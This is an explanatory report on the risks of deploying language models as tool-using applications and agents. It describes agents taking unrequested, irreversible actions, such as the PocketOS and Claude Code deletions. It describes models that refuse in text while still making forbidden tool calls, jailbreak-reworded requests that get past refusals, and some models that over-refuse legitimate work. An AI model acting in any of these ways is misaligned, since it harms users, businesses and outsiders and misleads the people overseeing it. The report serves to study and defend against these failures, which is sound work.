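# Risks of deploying large language models in applications beyond the laboratory and the chatbot

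## Laboratory tests, chatbots and embedded applications

A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. For most of their history, people used these models either in laboratories, where researchers type prompts and grade the replies, or in chatbots, where members of the public ask questions and read the answers. Companies now also build models into mail clients, coding tools, hiring systems and customer-service desks, where the output may reach other software before anyone has read it. Some of the input comes from strangers, and some of the people affected by a mistake have never used the product and may not know it exists.

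Such a product usually involves two parties. The *developer* trains the model, and the *builder*, which may be a company or one person, puts it into a product. For example, an airline that uses an OpenAI model to answer its customers is a builder. The developers' own documents use different terms. OpenAI calls the builder a "developer", and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it an "operator".

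### From text to action

The builder normally gives the model a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before the user types anything. Many of these instructions are routine. Lawfare quotes a line from the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 that tells the model to leave out bullet points and bold type when a person asks for plain formatting. An airline might use its system prompt to set out its refund policy and a tone of voice. Users rarely see these instructions. OpenAI (2025) notes in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that users may not know the instructions exist and may have different goals from the builder. Anthropic observes in its constitution for Claude that builders often do not follow conversations in real time, and that some run automated pipelines with no human user.

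So far the model only produces text. To let it do something, the builder gives it tools. A *tool call* is a structured output that software executes, such as a database query or a file deletion. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for builders, lists issuing refunds for a lost order among its examples of what a tool might do. For an airline, one such call would run like this:

1. The airline's software sends the model the system prompt, the customer's message and a list of tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
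2. The model returns a short piece of structured text in place of a reply to the customer, for example `{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"booking": "QX7R2M", "amount": 412.50}}`.
3. The airline's software reads the name and the arguments and runs the matching function, which instructs the payment system. The money moves here.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
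5. The model writes a sentence to the customer, or makes another call.

No money has moved at step 2. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The builder's code runs the tool or, for a few tools such as web search, the developer's servers do. This makes the gap between steps 2 and 3 a natural place for a safety check. The builder can cap the amount, hold the call until an employee approves it, or include no check.

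OpenAI's strict mode makes the call fit the declared format, but a correctly formatted refund can still go to the wrong customer. The same guide recommends a better protection, which is to take decisions away from the model. If the software already knows which order the customer is asking about, the builder should supply the order number in code instead of letting the model fill it in.

An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions through tools until it finishes or something stops it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from *workflows*, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and the model only completes each one. An agent chooses each step based on the result of the last. Anthropic warns that errors can compound in agents. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a fifty-step task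 has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of being completed without error. The actual rate can be higher or lower, because agents sometimes repair a mistake and sometimes build on it.

Convention determines how much of this a system must do to count as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and the ability to write to a computer as well as read from it.

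### How models moved into products

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In 2020 it began selling access to the larger GPT-3 through a programming interface, which let other companies' software send text to the model and receive text back. It released ChatGPT to the general public in November 2022. Microsoft added a model to its Bing search engine in early 2023, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT plug-ins that spring. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) cited plug-ins that could reach Gmail and a web browser, as well as AutoGPT, a program that chained GPT-4 calls to pursue a goal on someone's computer. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) counted 67 agentic systems up to the end of 2024. The earliest dated from the start of 2023, and about half had appeared in the last six months of that period. Of the 30 products that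 Staufer and colleagues examined a year later, 24 had been released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the agent OpenClaw drew still more attention and worry.

All of this is *open deployment*, which means making a model available in settings that its developer does not control. It is a separate choice from publishing the model's weights, though people often confuse the two. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once they are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index ran mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which are closed models that builders rent access to. A developer that keeps its weights private can still change the model or cut off a builder, but keeping them private does not give it control over the system prompt, tools or documents used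 with the model.

### Four settings compared

A system's *harm profile* is whom it can harm, by what route, and how quickly, widely and reversibly. Its *controllability* is how well people can foresee, notice, stop and undo what it does after deployment. One can be good while the other is poor. For example, an assistant that overpays refunds by a few dollars has a mild harm profile, but its controllability is poor if nobody reads the payment records.

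| Setting | Who supplies the input | Who reads the output | What the system can change | Whom an error can harm | Can people undo an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Researchers, who write or select the prompts | Researchers or grading software | Nothing outside the test environment, if the isolation holds | Almost nobody directly | Yes, they can discard the run |
| Chatbot | The user, plus the builder through the system prompt | The user, before anything happens | What the user believes and decides | The user, and people affected by what the user does next | Usually, until someone acts on the answer |
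| Embedded application | The user, the builder, company databases, and strangers whose mail or documents the model reads | Often other software, sometimes an employee | Records, messages, payments or decisions, depending on the connections | Users, the builder, and outsiders such as job applicants | It depends on the action: a record yes, a sent email no |
| Agent | All of these, plus the results of its own earlier actions | The model itself at the next step; a person may see only the end | Whatever its tools and permissions reach | Anyone within that reach | Often with difficulty, because later steps build on earlier ones |

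I think the third column matters most. A chatbot gives its output to a person, and even a careless person can decline to act on it.

 

When software reads the output, that pause exists only if the builder adds it. Casper and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, for instance by running malicious code that a model wrote, while an agent can break into a website directly. The input column also matters, because strangers can hide instructions in material the model reads, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

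A real product can span more than one row. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent handles everything from plain question-and-answer to autonomous action on websites in a single interface, so a user may not realise which request will have consequences outside the chat window. It asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, proceeds without such approvals once the user has started it.

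The index also gives some idea, based on public documents, of how controllable these products are. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but Staufer and colleagues found none for four agents that run autonomously. Twelve of the 30 offered no usage monitoring beyond, at most, a notice when the user hit a limit. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have controls that the documents don't mention.

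### The refund example

Chan and colleagues draw finer distinctions than the table's four rows. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. A dispute over an air fare illustrates these characteristics.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, consulted a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Airline employees later said that this was not allowed. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88, roughly the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. The chatbot could only answer questions, whatever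 software ran it. Suppose an airline now replaces such a chatbot with a language model connected to an `issue_refund` tool.

*Directness of impact*, the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening, changes most. An airline employee had to accept the chatbot's wrong answer to Moffatt before any money could move, and none did. With the tool, the same misreading of the policy leads directly to a payment. The harm profile also changes, because the airline now loses money when the system wrongly approves a request, and a customer whose request is wrongly denied may find no employee to appeal to.

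*Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without specific instructions on how to do it. A question about the refund policy can be answered from the written policy, but an instruction to "resolve the customer's complaint" leaves the model to determine whether a refund is due, how large it should be and what proof to require.

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. In customer service, that objective could be the number of successful resolutions, since Anthropic reports that several companies charge only for those. An assistant tuned to raise that number may give refunds too freely, because a refund closes most complaints. Chan and colleagues describe a simpler case of the same failure, in which a system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing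 video game circled endlessly for points and never finished the course.

*Long-term planning* is the degree to which a system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon. The example shows this only weakly, because looking up a booking, checking eligibility, paying and updating the record takes just a few steps. Still, an error in the first step carries through to the last. An assistant that managed a month's refund budget would be a better example.

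By itself, the tool guarantees only more directness. The other three characteristics depend on what the builder asks for and how the developer trained the model. A refund program with fixed rules also pays out without human approval, and few people would call it an agent. Chan and colleagues make the same point about factory robots, which are highly autonomous but confined to one intended outcome. Casper and colleagues used the four characteristics to decide what belonged in their index, and left out many customer-service systems that their makers might well call agents. A refund assistant could fail to meet those criteria and still lose a great deal of money, so the label "agent" is a poor guide to which systems are risky.

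### Does talk of agency excuse people?

One objection to calling software an agent is that it lets people avoid responsibility for what the software does. In the Moffatt case, for example, the tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* covers this argument.

Chan and colleagues reply that agency is distinct from responsibility. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee had agency. Likewise, a company can be responsible for a system that acts on its behalf. They add that blame should extend beyond individuals, since economic incentives and company culture also push systems into use. They chose the word "agency" deliberately, to counter the view that designers fully control what their systems do. They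 argue that people who rule out agency in software from the start will not recognise when they are handing over their own.

The tribunal's reasoning fits this reply well. The tribunal found that the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not need to decide how much control the airline had over each sentence the chatbot wrote.

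The reply does not settle how to divide responsibility when several companies share the work. Anthropic deals with its own part by contract. Operators who accept its usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use within their platforms. Responsibility is harder to divide for HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to set up their own agents. As Staufer and colleagues describe it, the platform cannot anticipate every use, the business that deploys the agent cannot inspect the model's behaviour, and the model comes from OpenAI. The employment analogy involves only one employer, whereas each of the three companies involved in Breeze could say the other two are responsible.

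## Why refusals learned in chat weaken when a model can act

If an airline's refund assistant declines a request for another passenger's travel records, that behaviour comes mostly from the model's developer rather than the airline. Developers train models in *refusal*, which means declining requests the model judges harmful. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare written replies and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers also test refusal through written replies, by sending harmful prompts and counting how often the model declines. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the overwhelming majority of which look only at text.

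A model can write a sentence to the user and call a tool in the same turn, but these are separate outputs and the format doesn't require them to agree. Cartagena and Teixeira describe a pharmaceutical test in which a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but also called the tools that query and export clinical records. A user who saw only the text would think the model had refused.

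Cartagena and Teixeira report that Kumar and colleagues had earlier built a browser agent on GPT-4o, which pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours once people had reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. Andriushchenko and colleagues then built AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent harmful tasks and the tools to carry them out. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a second model uses a rubric to score each run for harm from 0 to 1, so an agent that tries and fails scores lower than one that succeeds. A separate check marks the run as a refusal if the agent declines at any point, even after several tool calls.

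Those two averages don't show whether an agent refuses a harmful task and completes it in the same run. An agent that refuses in half its runs and completes the task in half may do one or the other each time, or both in the same runs. Cartagena and Teixeira designed their benchmark to distinguish these cases.

### The GAP benchmark

In February 2026 they tested six models in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had four or five mock tools containing invented personal data, seven requests the model should refuse, and two legitimate requests as controls. Five of the seven forbidden requests used a known *jailbreak*, a wording meant to get around refusals, and the other two were stated plainly. With repetitions and variations, the tests produced 17,420 data points, 13,533 of them from the forbidden requests.

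The main measures are:

- A run is *text-safe* if the model's final message contains a refusal and none of the planted personal data.
- A run is *tool-call-safe* if the model attempted no forbidden call.
- A run counts as a *GAP* case if it is text-safe but not tool-call-safe.

A GAP rate of zero can be bad news, because a model that never refuses also scores zero.

Every request ran under three system prompts. The neutral one told the model to use the available tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced one added an instruction to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain a refusal instead of proceeding. The tool-encouraging one told the model to call the relevant tools first and to call them proactively. Cartagena and Teixeira report these tool-call-safe rates on the forbidden requests, in per cent:

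| Model | Safety-reinforced | Neutral | Tool-encouraging | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 80 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 31 | 16 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57 | 33 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38 | 21 | 50 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 30 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 23 | 15 | 45 |

A few sentences from the builder can therefore change a model's behaviour by 21 to 57 points. A developer that tested GPT-5.2 under the first prompt would have learned little about a product that used the third. DeepSeek V3.2 moved in the opposite direction to the one expected under the tool-encouraging prompt because it called fewer tools when told to call more, which nobody has explained.

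Under the safety-reinforced prompt, all six models still produced GAP cases, 219 in total, or about 5% of the forbidden-request runs. In 167 of them, the model made exactly one forbidden call. Nearly half of the 219 came from legal requests, perhaps because words like "privilege" and "confidentiality" easily trigger a written refusal.

Under the benchmark's tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79.3%) it also attempted a forbidden call, which makes them GAP cases. The share of text refusals accompanied by such an attempt was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. GAP cases made up 28% of all GPT-5.2's runs under that prompt. In another 54% of its runs, the model made the forbidden call and put the personal data in its answer.

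### The same request with and without tools

Cartagena and Teixeira always gave the models tools, so their numbers cannot show how much refusal the tools took away. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, measured that. Working at KU Leuven, they took harmful requests from AgentHarm and put each to eight open-weight models, of 8 to 70 billion parameters, in five conditions:

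1. *Chat.* The model has no tools and answers in prose.
2. *Agent prompt.* A system prompt encourages tool use, but there are no tools.
3. *Tools visible.* The model can see the tools, including the ones the harmful task needs, but has instructions to answer in prose.
4. *Tools visible, mixed instructions.* The same as the third condition, except that the system prompt also contains its usual instruction to emit tool calls.
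5. *Told to act.* The model sees the tools and has instructions to carry out the request.

Between the first condition and the last, refusal fell in every model, by 15.5 points in Gemma-4-12B and by 84.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The agent prompt alone made little difference. The two models below mark the extremes in how much of the fall had happened before anyone told the model to act (refusal rates in per cent):

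| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Tools visible, mixed instructions | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |

By the fourth condition, seven of the eight models had shown more than half of their total fall in refusals, and Llama-3.1-70B had shown 88% of it. The exception was Qwen3-32B, at 35%, where most of the fall came with the explicit instruction to act. But the fourth condition contains contradictory instructions, since the system prompt asks for tool calls and the request asks for prose. The third condition avoids this conflict, and there the visible tools account for 23% to 62% of the fall. A visible, usable tool therefore weakens refusal in all eight models, but it explains more than half of the fall only in Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-20b.

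Models refused between 72.5% and 99.8% of requests in chat, but between 9.6% and 79.4% when the researchers told them to act. A model's rank in chat was also a poor guide to its rank when told to act.

Other comparisons also found that models refused less or broke policy more when they could act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on identical prompts and policies with and without tools, and found violations when tools were available, even in models that had complied in text. In *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, DeepSeek-R1 refused 53.7% of requests on its own and 12.1% when it ran inside WebThinker, a research agent.

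Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, asked how often a particular refusal fails to carry over. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets, so that each harmful request existed in a chat version and in versions with tools, and calculated

$$\text{conditioned divergence} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}.$$

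Across five open models, this rate was between 10% and 52% under ordinary wording. It covers only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model can't improve its score by refusing more or less often there, but it can by rarely using tools. Command R 7B, which had the lowest rate, made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the availability of tools. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the AgentHarm request unchanged, so their study is a better test of the tools' effect.

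### Recognising harm and refusing it

Refusals may weaken because the model represents a request as less harmful when the request is a task to carry out with tools. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations just before it produced its first word. They averaged the activations separately for harmful and benign requests, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction in activation space. A new request's harm reading is how far its activations lie along that direction.

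A direction calculated from chat also separated harmful requests from benign ones when the requests involved tools, so the information was still present. Its scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. The score is the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher reading than a random benign one, and 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

The refusal threshold, the reading at which a model refuses half the time, was higher with tools than in chat for all eight models. In chat, most of the models refused nearly everything in the harmful set, including requests with low readings. With tools, they mostly went ahead until the reading passed a certain point and then refused sharply more often. Refusal rates in the two settings differed most for the third of requests with the lowest readings, by 43 to 98 percentage points. Builders should therefore worry most about requests that are harmful but not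 flagrant, which a refund assistant is likely to get often.

Gupta and colleagues used the same subtraction to obtain what they call a refusal direction, and found that tools lowered the reading in four of their five models. The drop could suggest that the models perceive less harm, but it may be a side effect of a different prompt, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that their readings moved no more than readings along random directions. Setting the reading back to its chat level did not repair the behaviour. In four of Gupta and colleagues' models, it averted only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls. In Gemma 3 27B it averted 90%, nearly always because the model stopped calling tools altogether.

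Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that the difference comes from training. Their *dual pathway hypothesis* is that choosing words and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes inside the model, and that safety training has mostly reached the first. Their own results count against a strong version of this hypothesis. The safety-reinforced prompt raised GPT-5.2's tool-call-safe rate from 31% to 73%, so written instructions do affect tool calls. Rodríguez and colleagues say that their experiments cannot trace the difference to any stage of training.

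### Story and format pull in opposite directions

A model acting as an agent is given a role, a situation and named colleagues, and it must respond with a tool call instead of a sentence. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) separates the effects of these changes in a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Its test cases are conflicts in which the model must either take a harmful action or give up a goal assigned in its instructions.

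The model was more likely to refuse when a conflict was set in a fictional scenario than when it was presented as a bare choice. The log-odds of the harmful option fell by roughly 7.5, a large shift, and the conflicts that had been riskier as bare choices mostly remained so. In the same scenario, the model chose harm in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to issue a tool call.

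They split each rate into two factors, the share of responses that settle the conflict either way and the share of those that settle it harmfully:

$$0.917 \times 0.521 \approx 0.478 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.869 \times 0.849 \approx 0.738.$$

With tool calls, the model resolved the conflict slightly less often than it did in writing, but in the cases it resolved, it chose a harmful action far more often. Part of the difference may arise because the model had only five tools to choose from, while in writing it could propose any action.

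In a simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the relevant facts for itself, the harm rate was only 2.8%. That figure is misleadingly low because 84% of the runs never settled the conflict. About one in six of the runs that did settle it ended in harm, so a more capable agent that reached a decision every time might have a much higher harm rate.

Another result suggests that a model's words and tool calls are not entirely separate channels. When the model first gave a one-word choice and then acted on it, a harmful call followed a choice to refuse in only about 3% of responses. The GAP benchmark instead scores refusal in the final message, which the model writes after its tool calls.

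### How far this applies to real products

That order affects how to interpret the 219 cases. A model may look up a record, find that it is confidential and then properly decline to repeat it. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but argue that the query is itself the violation. Their argument is reasonable for a patient database, though a lookup whose result nobody sees does less harm than a disclosure. It is stronger for a refund tool, because the money has already moved by the time the model refuses.

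Their mock tools also make things look worse than they would be in a hospital or a bank. The tools return everything, with no log-in and no permissions, and in four of the six fields any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden, whatever the model asked for. On the legitimate requests, the scoring rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's, which is not enough to explain the main results. Gupta and colleagues went further and inspected the arguments of each call, looking for instance for a trade without an approval ticket, and unsafe calls still followed 10% to 52% of chat refusals. (A missing ticket may sometimes be clumsiness, of course.)

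Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads the table, but under the neutral prompt it made no tool call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models were tool-call-safe between 11% and 24% of the time, and Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude was mainly avoiding tools. That seems a little harsh, because a model should make no call when it gets a forbidden request, and leaving those runs out removes Claude's best results. Avoiding tools would be a fault if Claude also did it on legitimate work.

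*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the harm appears only on the screen and not in the user's request. Five proprietary models carried out the harm far less often than the others. But three of the five did so partly by not acting. They completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the matching harmless tasks, while the models outside the five completed 91.8% to 99.6%.

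Reasoning also makes a large difference. Rodríguez and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could. In *SEAM*, the open-weight and flagship models carried out the harm in 70.9% to 91.6% of tasks without reasoning, and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. The KU Leuven figures may therefore overstate the problem for products that let a model reason first, but reasoning would not eliminate it. Cartagena and Teixeira allowed reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 254 runs. By a rough keyword count, its reasoning had identified the attack before it made the call in 222 of them. In one of these, the model reasoned that the tools' own access controls would handle permissions. They did in that case, but a builder who was relying on the model as the control would have had no protection from either.

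Most of the other evidence comes from smaller or older models, and developers have replaced the six models tested in the GAP benchmark since February. *SEAM*'s results for proprietary models suggest that stronger models are safer here but somewhat less useful. The rates above are therefore not reliable forecasts for a current product.

The language of a request is a neglected factor that can make models more likely to act on harmful requests. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, translated harmful requests into six languages and counted how often ten models fetched a web page that would help with them. The average rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in translation. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 21.3% in English to 77.4% in Igbo. The four closed models called tools on about 95% of benign requests in both English and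 Igbo, so the increase was not simply due to more tool use overall. The GAP benchmark used only English, so its rates may be too low for a product whose customers write in other languages, such as Igbo.

### Attempts to close the gap

If safety training changed only what a model writes, further training on text should not reduce its harmful tool calls. The same three researchers tested this in an earlier study, *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), using seven small open models with a tool for fetching web pages. They first confirmed the mismatch between what the models wrote and what they did, finding a written refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of harmful calls. They then trained each model on 80 plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls.

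The rate of harmful calls dropped by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, and all three still made at least 94.9% of the benign calls. So refusals learned in text can carry over to tools. But the training impaired tool use in the other four models. Two stopped calling tools on benign requests, one produced repeated fragments of calls, and one lost about a fifth of its benign calls. The researchers did one training run per model, with a read-only tool, and they describe the result as a pilot.

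They did not train on refusals of tool calls, and they leave a direct comparison of the two methods to future work. Cartagena and Teixeira make a similar proposal, that human raters should judge what an agent does as well as what it writes, but they haven't tried it. This evidence doesn't show whether such training would close the gap in a frontier model.

A model can withhold the tool call and still give a harmful answer, so a low call rate doesn't show that it is safe. Before the extra training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but in 64.5% of the responses without a call, it gave a harmful answer from memory.

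Builders usually cannot retrain a model, but they can change how it works in their product. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) added a step of explicit safety reasoning and let the agent select refusal as an action, as it would select a tool. With these changes, GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing no harmful tasks to refusing over 90%, and they still completed 93% and 99% of benign tasks, respectively. The starting rate of zero somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the original agent had no mechanism for refusing and GPT-4o's harm score was already only 0.31, but that score still fell to 0.07. The result is consistent with Jaipersaud and Creager's finding that a refusal holds when the model commits to it before acting.

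*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared several defences on AgentHarm and found that all of them substantially raised refusals of harmless tasks. An airline whose assistant turns away honest customers because of such a defence will be tempted to remove it.

Better instructions take almost no effort to add, and they help, but they aren't enough. Gupta and colleagues found that a safety-reinforced prompt cut conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, safety warnings in the system prompt, the tool description or both reduced harmful calls by 14.2 points on average. With warnings in both places, the models still made the call on between 6% and 72% of harmful requests.

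The remaining option is to block forbidden actions with software outside the model, which does not depend on the model refusing. Cartagena and Teixeira put a program between the model and its tools that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. Under the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and disclosed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the test could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 points. A cap on refunds in the airline's own software would work the same way.

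## Unrequested and irreversible actions by deployed agents

The tests in the previous section mostly began with harmful requests. An agent can also do serious damage while working on a harmless request, and training it to refuse does little to prevent this because the request isn't one it should refuse. A database deletion in April 2026 shows how this happens. Both the company that lost the data and the company that hosted it published accounts of the incident.

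### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts software and databases for others. On Friday 24 April, an agent was doing a routine job for PocketOS in Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published his account the next day. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's a few days later. Together they describe this sequence:

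1. The agent was working in *staging*, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a login credential that did not match.
2. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, the storage area that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.
3. To delete a volume it needed a *token*, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
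4. The token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, including *production*, the live system that customers use.
5. The agent sent one delete request. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the live database. PocketOS's backups were stored with it and disappeared from view at the same time.

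Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old, and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The firms were his customers and had no part in the decision to use a coding agent.

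Crane wrote all this before he knew whether the data could be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway had recovered it, apparently in full, by 27 April. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of hardware failure or disaster, and Abdelwahab says the delete request had only made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS still lost about three days of normal operation and a good deal of labour.

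Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. A customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests sent by software and also delayed the deletion of backups.

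Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says they could not, and that customers had been asking for restrictions for years. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. They agree on how much this token could do, which is what mattered for the loss.

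Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the rules it had broken. He treats this as a confession, but the model wrote the explanation after the event, and it may not describe how the model chose the action. The rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of the rule but arguably not its wording. People who write such rules cannot list every destructive action, and Crane concludes that the hosting company's software has to enforce the limits.

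In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, calls the incident a failure of access control, which is only partly right. The broad token made the loss possible, and an ordinary script with the same token could have deleted the same volume. But somebody would have had to write a script to do that, whereas the agent used the token for a reason no person had considered.

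### Permissions, speed and reversibility

The size of such a loss depends on how much the agent can reach, how quickly it acts compared with the people who might stop it, and how much they can restore. A simple formula puts these together:

$$L = (1-\rho)\,\min(V,\ vt) + cR$$

Here $V$ is the value of everything the agent's credentials can reach, $v$ is the rate at which it destroys value, $t$ is the time until somebody stops it, and $\rho$ is the share that people later restore. The final term is the cost of waiting for the data, where $c$ is the cost per hour and $R$ is the number of hours until the data returns.

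At PocketOS, $v$ was so high that $t$ hardly mattered. Nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds, so the agent destroyed everything on the volume. Because Railway recovered the data, $\rho$ was close to 1 and the first term close to zero, so the remaining loss was the three days of disruption. A token limited to staging would have made $V$ small. The 48-hour undo would have left $V$ unchanged but reduced $R$ from days to perhaps minutes.

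With the refund assistant from the first section, losses build up gradually. If it makes 40 refunds a day and overpays each by $5, it loses $200 a day. The total is $1,400 if someone notices after a week and $18,000 if no one notices for ninety days. Few customers will send the money back, so $\rho$ is close to zero. Closer monitoring would help a lot here, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the damage took nine seconds.

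A user's complaint suggests how fast an agent can work on an ordinary computer. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports the user's allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 466 files a second.

### Other losses, and how well people have confirmed them

Much of what is publicly known about such deletions comes from the person who lost the data. The PocketOS case is unusual because the hosting company confirmed the request, the token and the recovery.

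In 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells a tool for building software, reportedly destroyed a founder's database during a code freeze, when a team agrees not to change its live software. *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, a post by Danilchenko on a personal blog, describes the case second-hand. If the account is right, the failure resembles PocketOS's, because there was an instruction to change nothing but the software did not enforce it.

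Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one. The agent had unrestricted rights, as at PocketOS. Backups restored only part of the lost data, so $\rho$ was lower than at PocketOS and the rest was lost permanently. Claude Opus 5 is newer than the model PocketOS used, so a model upgrade had not eliminated this kind of mistake.

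In the most expensive recent case, which is also the most disputed, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported in October 2026 that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality television programme. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the newspaper's sources claimed that the agent had access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", but Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement. Both sides agree that the backup failed and the raw footage survived. The production company must edit the season again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

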